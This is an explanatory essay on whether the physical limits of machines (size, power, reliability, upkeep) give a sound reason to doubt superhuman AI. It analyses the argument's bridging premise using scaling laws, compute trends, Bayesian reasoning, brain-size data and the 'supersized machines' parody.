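# Do the physical limits of machines give a sound reason to doubt superhuman AI?

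## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and it runs on machines that fill buildings, use electricity, give off heat, wear out and need people to repair them. Some people infer from these facts that AI will not surpass humans, or at least that there is good reason to doubt it. Others draw a different conclusion from the same facts. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) wrote that physical laws will limit any thinking machine we might build, but he still predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. The argument therefore depends mostly on the steps from the physical facts to a conclusion about AI, and its defenders often leave those steps unstated.

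Superhuman capability means performing better than the best humans. An AI system can be superhuman at one task or in one field, across nearly all cognitive work, or compared with humanity's combined effort. As of December 2026, AI's progress differs greatly across these three levels.

### Compute, chips and scale

Most large AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network processes examples while a program repeatedly measures how far its outputs miss the target and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Running a trained model uses the parameters to produce an answer without changing them. Training a large model can occupy a single big installation for months. Running it takes far less hardware at any one moment, and many copies can run in different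 places, so a limit on the machine that trains a system does not necessarily apply to the machine that runs it.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a system. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part; FLOP/s is the rate per second. Most of this arithmetic happens on GPUs, chips that engineers first designed for drawing graphics, and a network of many chips working on one job is a cluster. To get a feel for the quantities, take a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, put 10,000 of them in a cluster and run it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full efficiency that comes to about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. (Real clusters manage less.)

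Compute is different from physical size, though the two are easy to confuse. Physical size means a machine's volume, mass, number of parts or power draw. A newer chip may do several times as much arithmetic as an older one that takes up the same space.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the effective compute behind AI grows by about one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, each year. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the compute a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less arithmetic. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, and they warn that each factor is uncertain. Only the growth in spending is mainly a matter of buying more machines. Better algorithms require no extra hardware, so the size of a data centre is a poor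 guide to the capability of the AI it runs.

### The argument in numbered form

The argument from physical limits has this shape:

1. Machines of a certain kind cannot exceed some limit on size, energy, reliability or upkeep.
2. Superhuman capability requires exceeding that limit.
3. So superhuman AI is impossible, or unlikely.

Line 2 is the bridging premise. Without it, line 1 is a remark about machines and nothing follows about AI.

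In the version about size and energy, the limit might be the power that one site can draw. Suppose a single data centre can draw at most one gigawatt (a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor), and that outdoing the best humans would take ten gigawatts in one place. Then no data centre will outdo them. The bridging premise is that the task takes ten gigawatts, and that figure needs support.

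In the version about breakdown, the first premise is that machines with more parts fail more often. Engineers describe reliability by the mean time between failures, the average running time from one breakdown to the next. If a chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 10,000 such chips will have a failure about every five hours. The second premise is that superhuman capability requires a computation that runs for a month without interruption, which this cluster would practically never finish.

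A less quantitative version of the argument is based on upkeep. Technicians replace failed fans and power supplies, and other people run the power stations and make replacement chips. If they all stopped work, the AI would eventually stop too. The bridging premise here is that superhuman capability requires self-sufficiency, the ability of an AI system and its machines to keep running and be replaced without human labour.

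All of these examples use invented premises, and real defenders of the argument offer better ones, drawn for instance from the energy use of the brain or the difficulty of moving data inside chips. But the examples already show that it is hard to choose a single limit that makes both lines true, which a successful version of the argument needs. If the limit is very generous, such as the speed of light, line 1 is safe because no machine will ever send a signal faster than that. Line 2 then looks hopeless, because nobody has shown that outdoing the best humans takes faster-than-light signals. If the limit is tight, such as the power available at the largest site this year, line 2 is easier to believe, but line 1 becomes false once somebody builds a larger site. The argument also needs capability to be the sort of property that a limit on size can constrain, which critics deny.

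### Never, not with present technology, not soon

"AI will not surpass humans" can mean at least three things: that it never will, that it won't with present technology, or that it won't soon. People switch between these meanings, often within one paragraph, though each needs different support.

"Never" requires a limit that holds for every machine anyone could build, which in practice means a law of nature. "Not with present technology" requires only a limit on the chips, power supplies and methods now in use, and a new kind of chip could remove it. "Not soon" is a claim about pace, such as how fast people can build power stations or improve chips. Establishing "never" would also establish the other two claims. Neither of them implies "never", and "not with present technology" does not even imply "not soon" if the technology changes fast. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the compute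 cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The trend may well break before then, but today's costs are still weak evidence of a barrier in the 2030s.

Walsh's essay helps keep these claims apart because its target is a fourth, the "technological singularity", in which machines improve their own intelligence at a runaway exponential rate. One of its arguments imagines a system whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. If the system starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, its total never passes 2. But a system that started at the level of the best humans would still approach twice that level (if a number can measure such a thing, which Walsh simply supposes), so a real limit can lie above human ability. Walsh expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher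 than those on brains, but also sees little reason why every limit on intelligence must lie far above human intelligence. That seems the right starting position, because physics guarantees that there is a limit, but we need evidence to tell how high it is.

### Valid, sound, and "a reason to doubt"

Logicians call an argument valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. They call it sound when it is valid and its premises are all true. "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly" is valid but not sound, because not all mammals can fly.

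With "impossible" in line 3, the argument from physical limits is valid as long as its terms keep the same meaning throughout. The phrase whose meaning usually shifts is "machines of a certain kind". If line 1 is about clusters of present-day GPUs, then line 3 can only be about AI that runs on those clusters, not about all AI. Once the phrase has a fixed meaning, the dispute is about soundness, and mostly about the bridging premise.

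Many doubters would say that the physical burdens of AI are a reason to doubt that it can become superhuman, not a proof that it can't. This claim is weaker and fairer to test. A fact counts against superhuman AI only if it would be more likely in a world where such AI is unattainable than in one where it is attainable.

Suppose someone is undecided, at 50%, on whether superhuman AI across nearly all cognitive work is attainable, and then learns that AI hardware takes up space, heats up and breaks. They should stay at 50%, because this fact was practically certain whether or not such AI is attainable. An attainable AI would run on hardware too.

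Now imagine different news. Over several years laboratories multiply their compute a thousandfold, and performance hardly moves. Say the chance of such a stall is 20% if superhuman AI is attainable and 60% if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells us to multiply each starting probability by the chance of the news:

- attainable: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- unattainable: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

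After a stall, the attainable share is 0.10 out of 0.40, so the person should drop from 50% to 25%, which is a real reason to doubt. If no stall comes, the person should rise to 67%. The chance of no stall was 80% if superhuman AI is attainable and 40% if it is not, which makes the attainable share 0.40 out of 0.60. Anyone who would have counted a stall as evidence against superhuman AI therefore has to count continued progress as evidence for it.

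The fact that machines need power does not meet this standard, but a measured quantity can. If the energy needed for each further gain in performance were rising much faster than anyone could supply it, that would be evidence for doubt, because it would be more likely if superhuman AI is out of reach than if it is achievable.

### The grades of superhuman capability in December 2026

Writers on AI draw the lines between grades slightly differently. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and distinguishes it from "domain-specific" cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a slightly lower bar, AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning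 new skills. Both definitions concern the broad grade, which covers nearly all cognitive work. Both are far more demanding than human-level AI, which *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases on the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and explicitly not on everyone's combined knowledge and skills.

**One task or field.** AI passed this mark long ago. Deep Blue, a chess-playing supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. Games are narrow, but these results are enough to refute the broadest form of the argument, that physical burdens keep machines from outdoing the best humans at anything. Deep Blue won even though it took up space, drew power and needed maintenance.

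The 2026 results are in much less confined fields. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their members confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann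 Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs all 175,187 modules compiling without an error.

Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann Hypothesis but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also admitted to presenting the complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Together, a person and an AI solved a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for over 160 years. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, reported that in September OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, with its results written out in Lean. Genewein and colleagues describe that result more exactly as a proof that solutions of the "forced" equations can blow up in finite time.

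The evidence from medicine is less clear. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* it was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The gaps are very large, but the patients were simulated, and UA.News's *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. The results put AI well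 above generalists working alone, but the study did not test whether it is better than the best diagnosticians, which is what "superhuman" requires.

**Nearly all cognitive work.** To show that a system has reached the broad grade, someone would have to compare it with the best people in field after field, and nobody has done so. Genewein and colleagues list achievements from 2026 that include porting a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Like the proofs, most of these achievements come from work where a computer can check the answer. Probably the largest open question about this grade is how well the same methods carry over to work with no such check, like running a company or judging a legal strategy. Genewein and colleagues treat human-level general AI as possible within a decade, and they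 leave open whether progress will then level off near the human range or continue far past it.

**Humanity's combined effort.** The collective grade lacks even an agreed test. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large organisations of humans, which is a lower bar than all of humanity. They project that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for ten years, it will be enough to run ten billion copies for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. They add that more advanced systems may each need much more compute, which would reduce the number. It is also undecided whether billions of copies would add up to more than billions of people, whose knowledge and skills differ. The bridging premise is easiest to believe at this grade, because matching the work of eight billion people might take an enormous quantity of machines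 and power.

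## Whether size and capability are different kinds of property

Critics of the argument from physical limits often reject it on the grounds that size and capability are different kinds of property. Size is an amount of something, such as mass or volume, while capability is what a system can do, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing a patient. On this view, a limit on how big a machine can be does not by itself imply a limit on how clever an AI can be.

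Spelled out, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit on one property limits another only if some relation ties the two together.
2. Size and capability are different properties, and the definition of neither mentions the other.
3. So a limit on size tells us nothing about capability until someone supplies the relation and gives evidence for it.

Line 2 is true of the usual definitions. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) observe that classical measures of intelligence leave out physical resources. They propose including them, for instance by counting how many bits a system learns about its surroundings per joule of energy, but warn that the resulting numbers depend on the benchmark. Energy matters to a machine that learns, even though the classical definitions omit it.

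Properties that differ in kind can still be related. The displacement of a car engine is a volume, and its power is something the engine can do, so the two differ in kind as clearly as size and capability. Yet Formula One has long capped displacement, because with a given design a smaller engine burns less fuel per stroke and delivers less power. The cap stopped working when the design changed. From 1966 the rules allowed 3 litres, or 1.5 litres with forced air intake, and by the mid-1980s the small turbocharged engines were far more powerful than the big ones. So a limit on one kind of property can constrain another, but how tightly depends on the relation between them, which engineers may be able to change.

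### Whether capability adds up

Physicists call a property extensive if it adds up when you join two systems. Two five-tonne machines together weigh ten tonnes, and volume, number of parts and power draw behave in much the same way. Temperature doesn't add up, so if you mix two buckets of water at 20 °C, the mixture is still at 20 °C. Physicists call properties like this intensive.

Running a second copy of a trained model doubles throughput, the amount of work finished in an hour, but it does not double capability. If one copy scores 60% on an exam, two copies do not score 120%. If both always choose their most likely answer, they give identical answers. If capability were extensive, defenders of physical limits could calculate its ceiling by multiplying capability per tonne by the largest possible tonnage.

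A team of copies is a harder case, because most AI models choose partly at random among likely answers, so copies can give different answers and a team can outperform its members. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, and a checker, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k copies succeeds is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 65% for 10 copies and 99.5% for 50.

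Where no such check exists, the copies might vote on an answer, but voting helps less than checking. If three independent copies are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one copy alone. If each copy has no chance of success, adding more copies doesn't help. In practice, copies of the same model also share blind spots, so the real gains are smaller than these formulas suggest.

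The answer therefore depends on the grade of superhuman capability. Outdoing the best humans at one task depends mostly on the quality of the best attempt, which adding machines of the same sort improves only under certain conditions. Outdoing humanity's combined effort depends much more on throughput, which does add up across machines, at least for work that copies can divide among themselves. A cap on the number of machines would cap the number of copies, so the objection that size and capability are different kinds of property is weaker at this grade than those who raise it tend to notice.

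### From ENIAC to the elephant

ENIAC, an early electronic computer that American engineers completed in 1945, weighed about 27 tonnes and did about 5,000 additions a second. A smartphone weighs around 200 grams and does more than a trillion arithmetic operations a second. This comparison shows that there is no fixed ratio between mass and computing power, but not that mass is irrelevant at a given time. In 1945, a machine ten times as fast as ENIAC would probably have been much bigger, and a defender of physical limits can say the same of machines built with the technology of any period.

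A cleaner comparison changes only the size of the hardware. If we move a trained model to hardware with half the volume, its parameters and arithmetic stay the same, so its answers do too, apart from tiny rounding differences. Volume alone therefore cannot determine capability. The new hardware does still need enough memory. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, and if it does not fit, it runs very slowly or not at all. When a task has a deadline, speed is also part of capability.

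Critics also cite a warehouse of idle chips, which has volume, mass and an enormous number of parts but can do nothing because nobody has loaded a trained model. The example shows that a large amount of hardware is not enough for capability. It does not refute the bridging premise, which is that capability requires size or energy. A fire likewise requires oxygen, even though oxygen alone is not enough to produce one.

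The elephant brain has a similar problem as a counterexample. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports about 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, roughly three times the 86 billion in a human brain. Nobody thinks elephants are three times as intelligent as people. But about 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that mammals use for much of their planning and reasoning, has only about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours. A defender can therefore reply that critics should have counted cortical neurons, which put the two species in the expected order.

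That reply works for elephants but fails for whales. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This is about twice the human number. One can adjust the measure for density, wiring or body size until humans come out on top, but a measure tuned to give that result is weak evidence about what intelligence requires. Comparisons between species show that organisation matters a great deal, but they don't establish the minimum number of neurons needed for any given ability.

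Comparisons among people hold the brain's basic design nearly constant. Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and squaring this one shows that about 6% of the variation in scores goes with variation in brain volume. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the person with the larger brain in a randomly chosen pair will have the higher score about 58% of the time.

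Both sides can cite the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and ability. It is far too weak for volume to stand in for ability, since many people with small brains outscore people with large ones. But a critic who says that size has nothing to do with capability has to explain why the correlation isn't zero. Both might have a common cause, such as nutrition or general health, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra volume increases ability. Brain size also varies little among living people. Neural networks offer a much better test, because researchers can make them a thousand times larger and measure how their capability changes.

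### What scaling laws add

The best argument against cleanly separating size from capability comes from AI itself. Neural networks were marginal for decades. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that what had held them back "was mainly a question of scale". In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network that ran on two graphics chips and had an error rate 40% lower than the best conventional rival's. Since then the compute used for leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year.

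Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, expressed the hunch about scale as a formula. They trained language models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. They measured each model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole text. A perfect predictor has a loss of zero, and worse predictions raise the loss.

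Loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute grew, provided the other two were not in short supply. For compute C, spent in the best way they could find, the fit was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
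|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Adding parameters reduces the loss somewhat more effectively, with an exponent of 0.076. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many. The review attributes the influence of the 2020 result less to these small exponents than to the range over which the pattern held, which let laboratories use cheap models to forecast how an expensive one would perform.

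Bigger networks may predict better partly for a geometric reason. A network seems to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, and the interference shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If so, the link between parameters and performance is more than a coincidence of training recipes.

This is the kind of measured relation the objection demands, and its returns diminish sharply. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". MacKenzie focuses on the word "log", since on a logarithmic curve every further equal gain takes the same *multiple* of resources. A doubter can then argue that if each step takes ten times as much compute as the last, and physics or money allows only a thousandfold more compute, three steps remain.

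The argument is reasonable and fails only if the relation shifts or if loss is a poor guide to capability, but both are partly true.

The relation moved within two years. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that laboratories had been making their models too large and feeding them too little text. They fitted the loss with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

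L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so for a fixed compute budget more parameters mean less data, and some balance of the two gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion as the budget increases.

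The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A later model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With nearly the same compute, the smaller model beat the larger one on a wide range of tests. Someone who said in 2021 that Gopher's score on one of those tests required 280 billion parameters would have been proved wrong by a factor of four within a year, with no new hardware.

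Recent work is more skeptical of the formulas. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that a single exponent fits its data poorly. Loss fell with an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and about 0.032 at large scale, so ten times the compute removes roughly 23% of the reducible loss in the first regime and only 7% in the second. If this holds for the largest models, it supports the doubters. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models.

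Loss is also only an indirect measure of what people care about, which is how well models do on actual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on whether the loss of small models predicts the task performance of larger ones. A straight-line trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) did find predictable results when it fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss.

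The two can both be right, because they fitted different things. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how. It uses scores from thousands of models to examine what the best ones achieve at each level of compute, after the extra training that developers add to the main run. Before that extra training, some models with more compute score worse than some with less. After it, the best models' scores rise consistently with compute along an S-shaped curve. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics. So compute seems to set something like an upper limit on scores, and many models fall short of it because their developers used the compute badly.

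Capability depends on machines, since more compute produces more capability with the methods of a given year. But this relationship doesn't establish how much compute a given superhuman ability needs. Optimists who extend a curve to predict superhuman AI at some number of FLOP, and doubters who extend it to show that the number is out of reach, both rely on a fit that may not hold beyond the data it was based on.

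### Price, compute, parameters and volume

The envelope also changes over time, and people who describe this change often confuse four quantities: the price of an answer, the compute that goes into a model, its number of parameters and the volume of its hardware. These can fall at different rates, and one can fall while another rises.

The most dramatic figures are for price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, an exam with PhD-level science questions, cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

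Other estimates are lower or vary far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall in price at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier figures ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to as much as a thousandfold at some performance levels. It attributes the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Only the last two have much to do with physical limits. Roodman and Bye find that the price drops fastest when a score is new, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. When that premium disappears, the price falls even if the hardware stays the same. Developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make the price of a score fall faster than the price of useful work. A 13-fold fall in price therefore doesn't establish a 13-fold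 fall in the energy or machinery needed.

Epoch AI separated the gains from using more compute from the gains from better software, and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs a whole data centre today would need about a thirty-sixth of it in two years. This estimate is more relevant to the argument than the price is, because compute requires energy and chips, while a price can fall for purely commercial reasons.

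A sixfold yearly gain seems to conflict with what Zhang and colleagues found. On four of their six benchmarks, the best attainable score at a given level of compute hardly changed from one period to the next. The short time span probably explains part of the conflict. They mostly fitted a curve to one period and tested it on the next, often only three months later. A sixfold yearly gain is less than 1.6-fold over three months, which such a test could miss. The kind of task may explain the rest, since scores on competition mathematics rose at fixed compute while scores on benchmarks that rely heavily on knowledge hardly changed.

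The number of parameters needed for a given level of performance has also fallen fast. A team led by Sun Maosong at Tsinghua University in Beijing defined a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model needs to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 9 billion has a density of 3. Across 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, according to the university's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, it grew about 170-fold over those 26 months.

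A model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, though. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size after being trained on more than four times as much text, with about the same total compute. Developers can deliberately train a small model on more text, using extra compute once so that the model takes little compute to run for years. The density figures measure how small a finished model can be, but not the size of the data centre needed to train it.

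A model's parameter count is not a physical size either, since the same parameters can be stored in a rack or on a memory card. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) make this point jokingly in a footnote to *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of arguments against superhuman AI. They complain that phrases like "massive neural networks" are likely to mislead readers because the size language is purely metaphorical.

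Volume is the quantity that people measure least, but one comparison is useful. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Abilities that needed data-centre hardware one year would therefore run on a desktop computer the next. This is the closest recorded case to the thought experiment about moving a model to smaller hardware, but the model on the desktop is usually a different, smaller one, and it may still have been trained on a large cluster.

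Even in hardware, total compute can grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments of Google's TPU, an AI chip, rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, while the total compute of the chips shipped doubled. Another entry reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. Whether such hardware gains can continue is a separate question.

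AI installations are still getting bigger. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier language model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, posted an image of a planned data centre laid over a map of Manhattan, where it covered much of the island's width. The hardware needed for a *fixed* capability shrinks, but laboratories use the savings to build more capable systems, so the hardware for the *best available* capability grows. Critics who cite only the first trend understate how much physical size matters, and doubters who cite only the second overstate it.

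The two trends affect bridging premises differently. The first challenges any premise of the form "this ability requires at least this much compute." If the sixfold estimate is right, a threshold that was accurate when measured will be about 200 times too high three years later. Such premises can still be true, but their defenders have to explain why the requirement will stop falling, and at what level.

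### A bridging premise that is probably true

At least one size requirement doesn't seem to fall with better training. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes reasoning, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, from isolated facts. A model can't infer the founding year of a student contest from anything else it knows, for example, so it has to store it. Earlier experiments suggest that language models can store between two and four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that is right, a model that must recall a given body of facts needs a minimum number of parameters, however clever its design.

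Li tested this with 1,400 questions, sorted into seven levels of obscurity and designed so that reasoning would not help. Across 93 open models with public sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for about 91% of the variation. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen at the rate of the Densing Law, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, the measured rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

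The method is coarse, and when Li uses it in reverse to estimate a model's size from its answers, the estimate can be off by a factor of three in either direction. But the argument behind it comes from information theory and is hard to dispute. The statistics that critics cite most, which show small new models matching large old ones, apply to reasoning, not to knowledge of facts.

Suppose a doubter's bridging premise is that superhuman knowledge requires more parameters than any machine can hold. Storing knowledge does take parameters, so this requirement can be compared with the physical limit. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database, would take about a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, that is two terabytes, which fits on a solid-state drive about the size of a stick of chewing gum. Running such a model at a useful speed takes much faster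 memory, perhaps a cabinet of GPUs. The model could also look facts up instead of storing them, as people do. The bridging premise fails here because machines can hold enough parameters, not because facts and silicon differ in kind.

Another premise linking size to capability might do better. The different-kinds objection can't rule that out in advance, because it shows only that an argument is missing such a premise, and it has no further force once someone supplies one. It works against anyone who argues directly from the size of machines to the limits of AI. But if a doubter names a capability and the minimum amount of some physical quantity it requires, and gives evidence for that minimum, critics have to check whether the requirement exceeds the limit, which Li's figures make possible.

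## Testing the argument by analogy: a parody about size, and the case of aircraft

Another way to test an argument is refutation by analogy. You keep the argument's form, change its subject to one where the answer is already known, and see whether true premises now lead to a false conclusion. If they do, the original reasoning is flawed too.

Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, discusses the writer Norman Podhoretz's argument that marijuana leads to heroin because nearly all heroin addicts smoked marijuana first. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts drank water first, so by the same reasoning water is a dangerous drug. His reply shows that Podhoretz's evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but it doesn't show that marijuana is safe. In the same way, an analogy can at best remove one reason for thinking that superhuman AI is impossible, and can't show that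 it is possible.

The new argument has to keep whatever gave the old one its force. Govier calls this the argument's core and says the technique works best when the second argument is clearly parallel and clearly flawed. People can disagree about what belongs to the core. For example, Podhoretz could have answered that buying marijuana brings people into contact with heroin dealers, while drinking water does not. If that was part of the original argument, the water version unfairly left it out. Pima Open's *Module 5*, a chapter of a free logic textbook, notes that when an argument is meant only to make its conclusion probable, its content matters more than its form.

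As Lander University's logic notes point out, nobody can refute a valid argument by analogy, and the full argument from physical limits is valid. Any parallel argument with a false conclusion must therefore have a false premise, but that doesn't show whether the premises about AI are true. Analogies can test the short version that many people use: machines carry heavy physical burdens, so AI will not surpass humans. That version leaves out the bridging premise.

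### The parody about supersized machines

The best-known use of this method in the debate about AI is *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which Garfinkel and colleagues, nine people in all, dated 1 April 2017. It "proves" seven times over that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The paper doesn't name its targets, but they are easy to recognise:

| Why no machine can be larger than a human | The argument about AI that it imitates |
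|---|---|
| 1. Nobody fully understands how the human body grows, so nobody can build anything larger. | Nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence, so nobody can build anything more intelligent. |
| 2. "Human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, so the phrase is meaningless. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. |
| 3. People can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, so human size has no upper limit. | With enough time, tools and colleagues people can understand anything, so nothing can be smarter. |
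| 4. Our ancestors had reason to fear large rivals, so belief in large machines is irrational. | Fear of AI comes from instincts about dominance, so the danger isn't real. |
| 5. A machine plus a human is always larger than the machine alone. | People working with AI will always beat AI alone. |
| 6. Real largeness, as in "living large", is not a physical property. | Machines lack consciousness, so they can never truly think. |
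| 7. Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem on unprovable statements rule out large machines. | Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem show that minds are more than computers. |

Some of these refutations are better than others. The first is very good. Biologists don't have a complete account of how a fertilised cell becomes an adult, yet builders put up cranes larger than any adult, so ignorance of how nature made something is a poor reason to think that engineers can't exceed it. The fifth is interesting because its premise is certainly true of size, since a person and a machine together are larger than the machine alone. The AI counterpart may be false, because a person who overrules a better chess program makes the team worse.

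The parody's last two arguments are less fair. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but he did not claim that computers must perform worse than people, so the sixth argument's joke about "living large" applies only to people who do draw that conclusion. The seventh is a series of equations followed by a statement that the remaining details are too dense for a general audience. This is funny, but it can't refute the physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known defender of such an argument, because it doesn't reproduce his reasoning.

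The footnotes also parody arguments about AI. One describes lamp posts as exceeding human size "in narrow dimensions", which mirrors the way people dismiss an AI's victory at chess. Another explains that the paper argues for "impossible" rather than "unlikely soon" because many of the academics who worry about large machines already accept that they are unlikely soon, but want to prepare anyway, just as people wear seatbelts.

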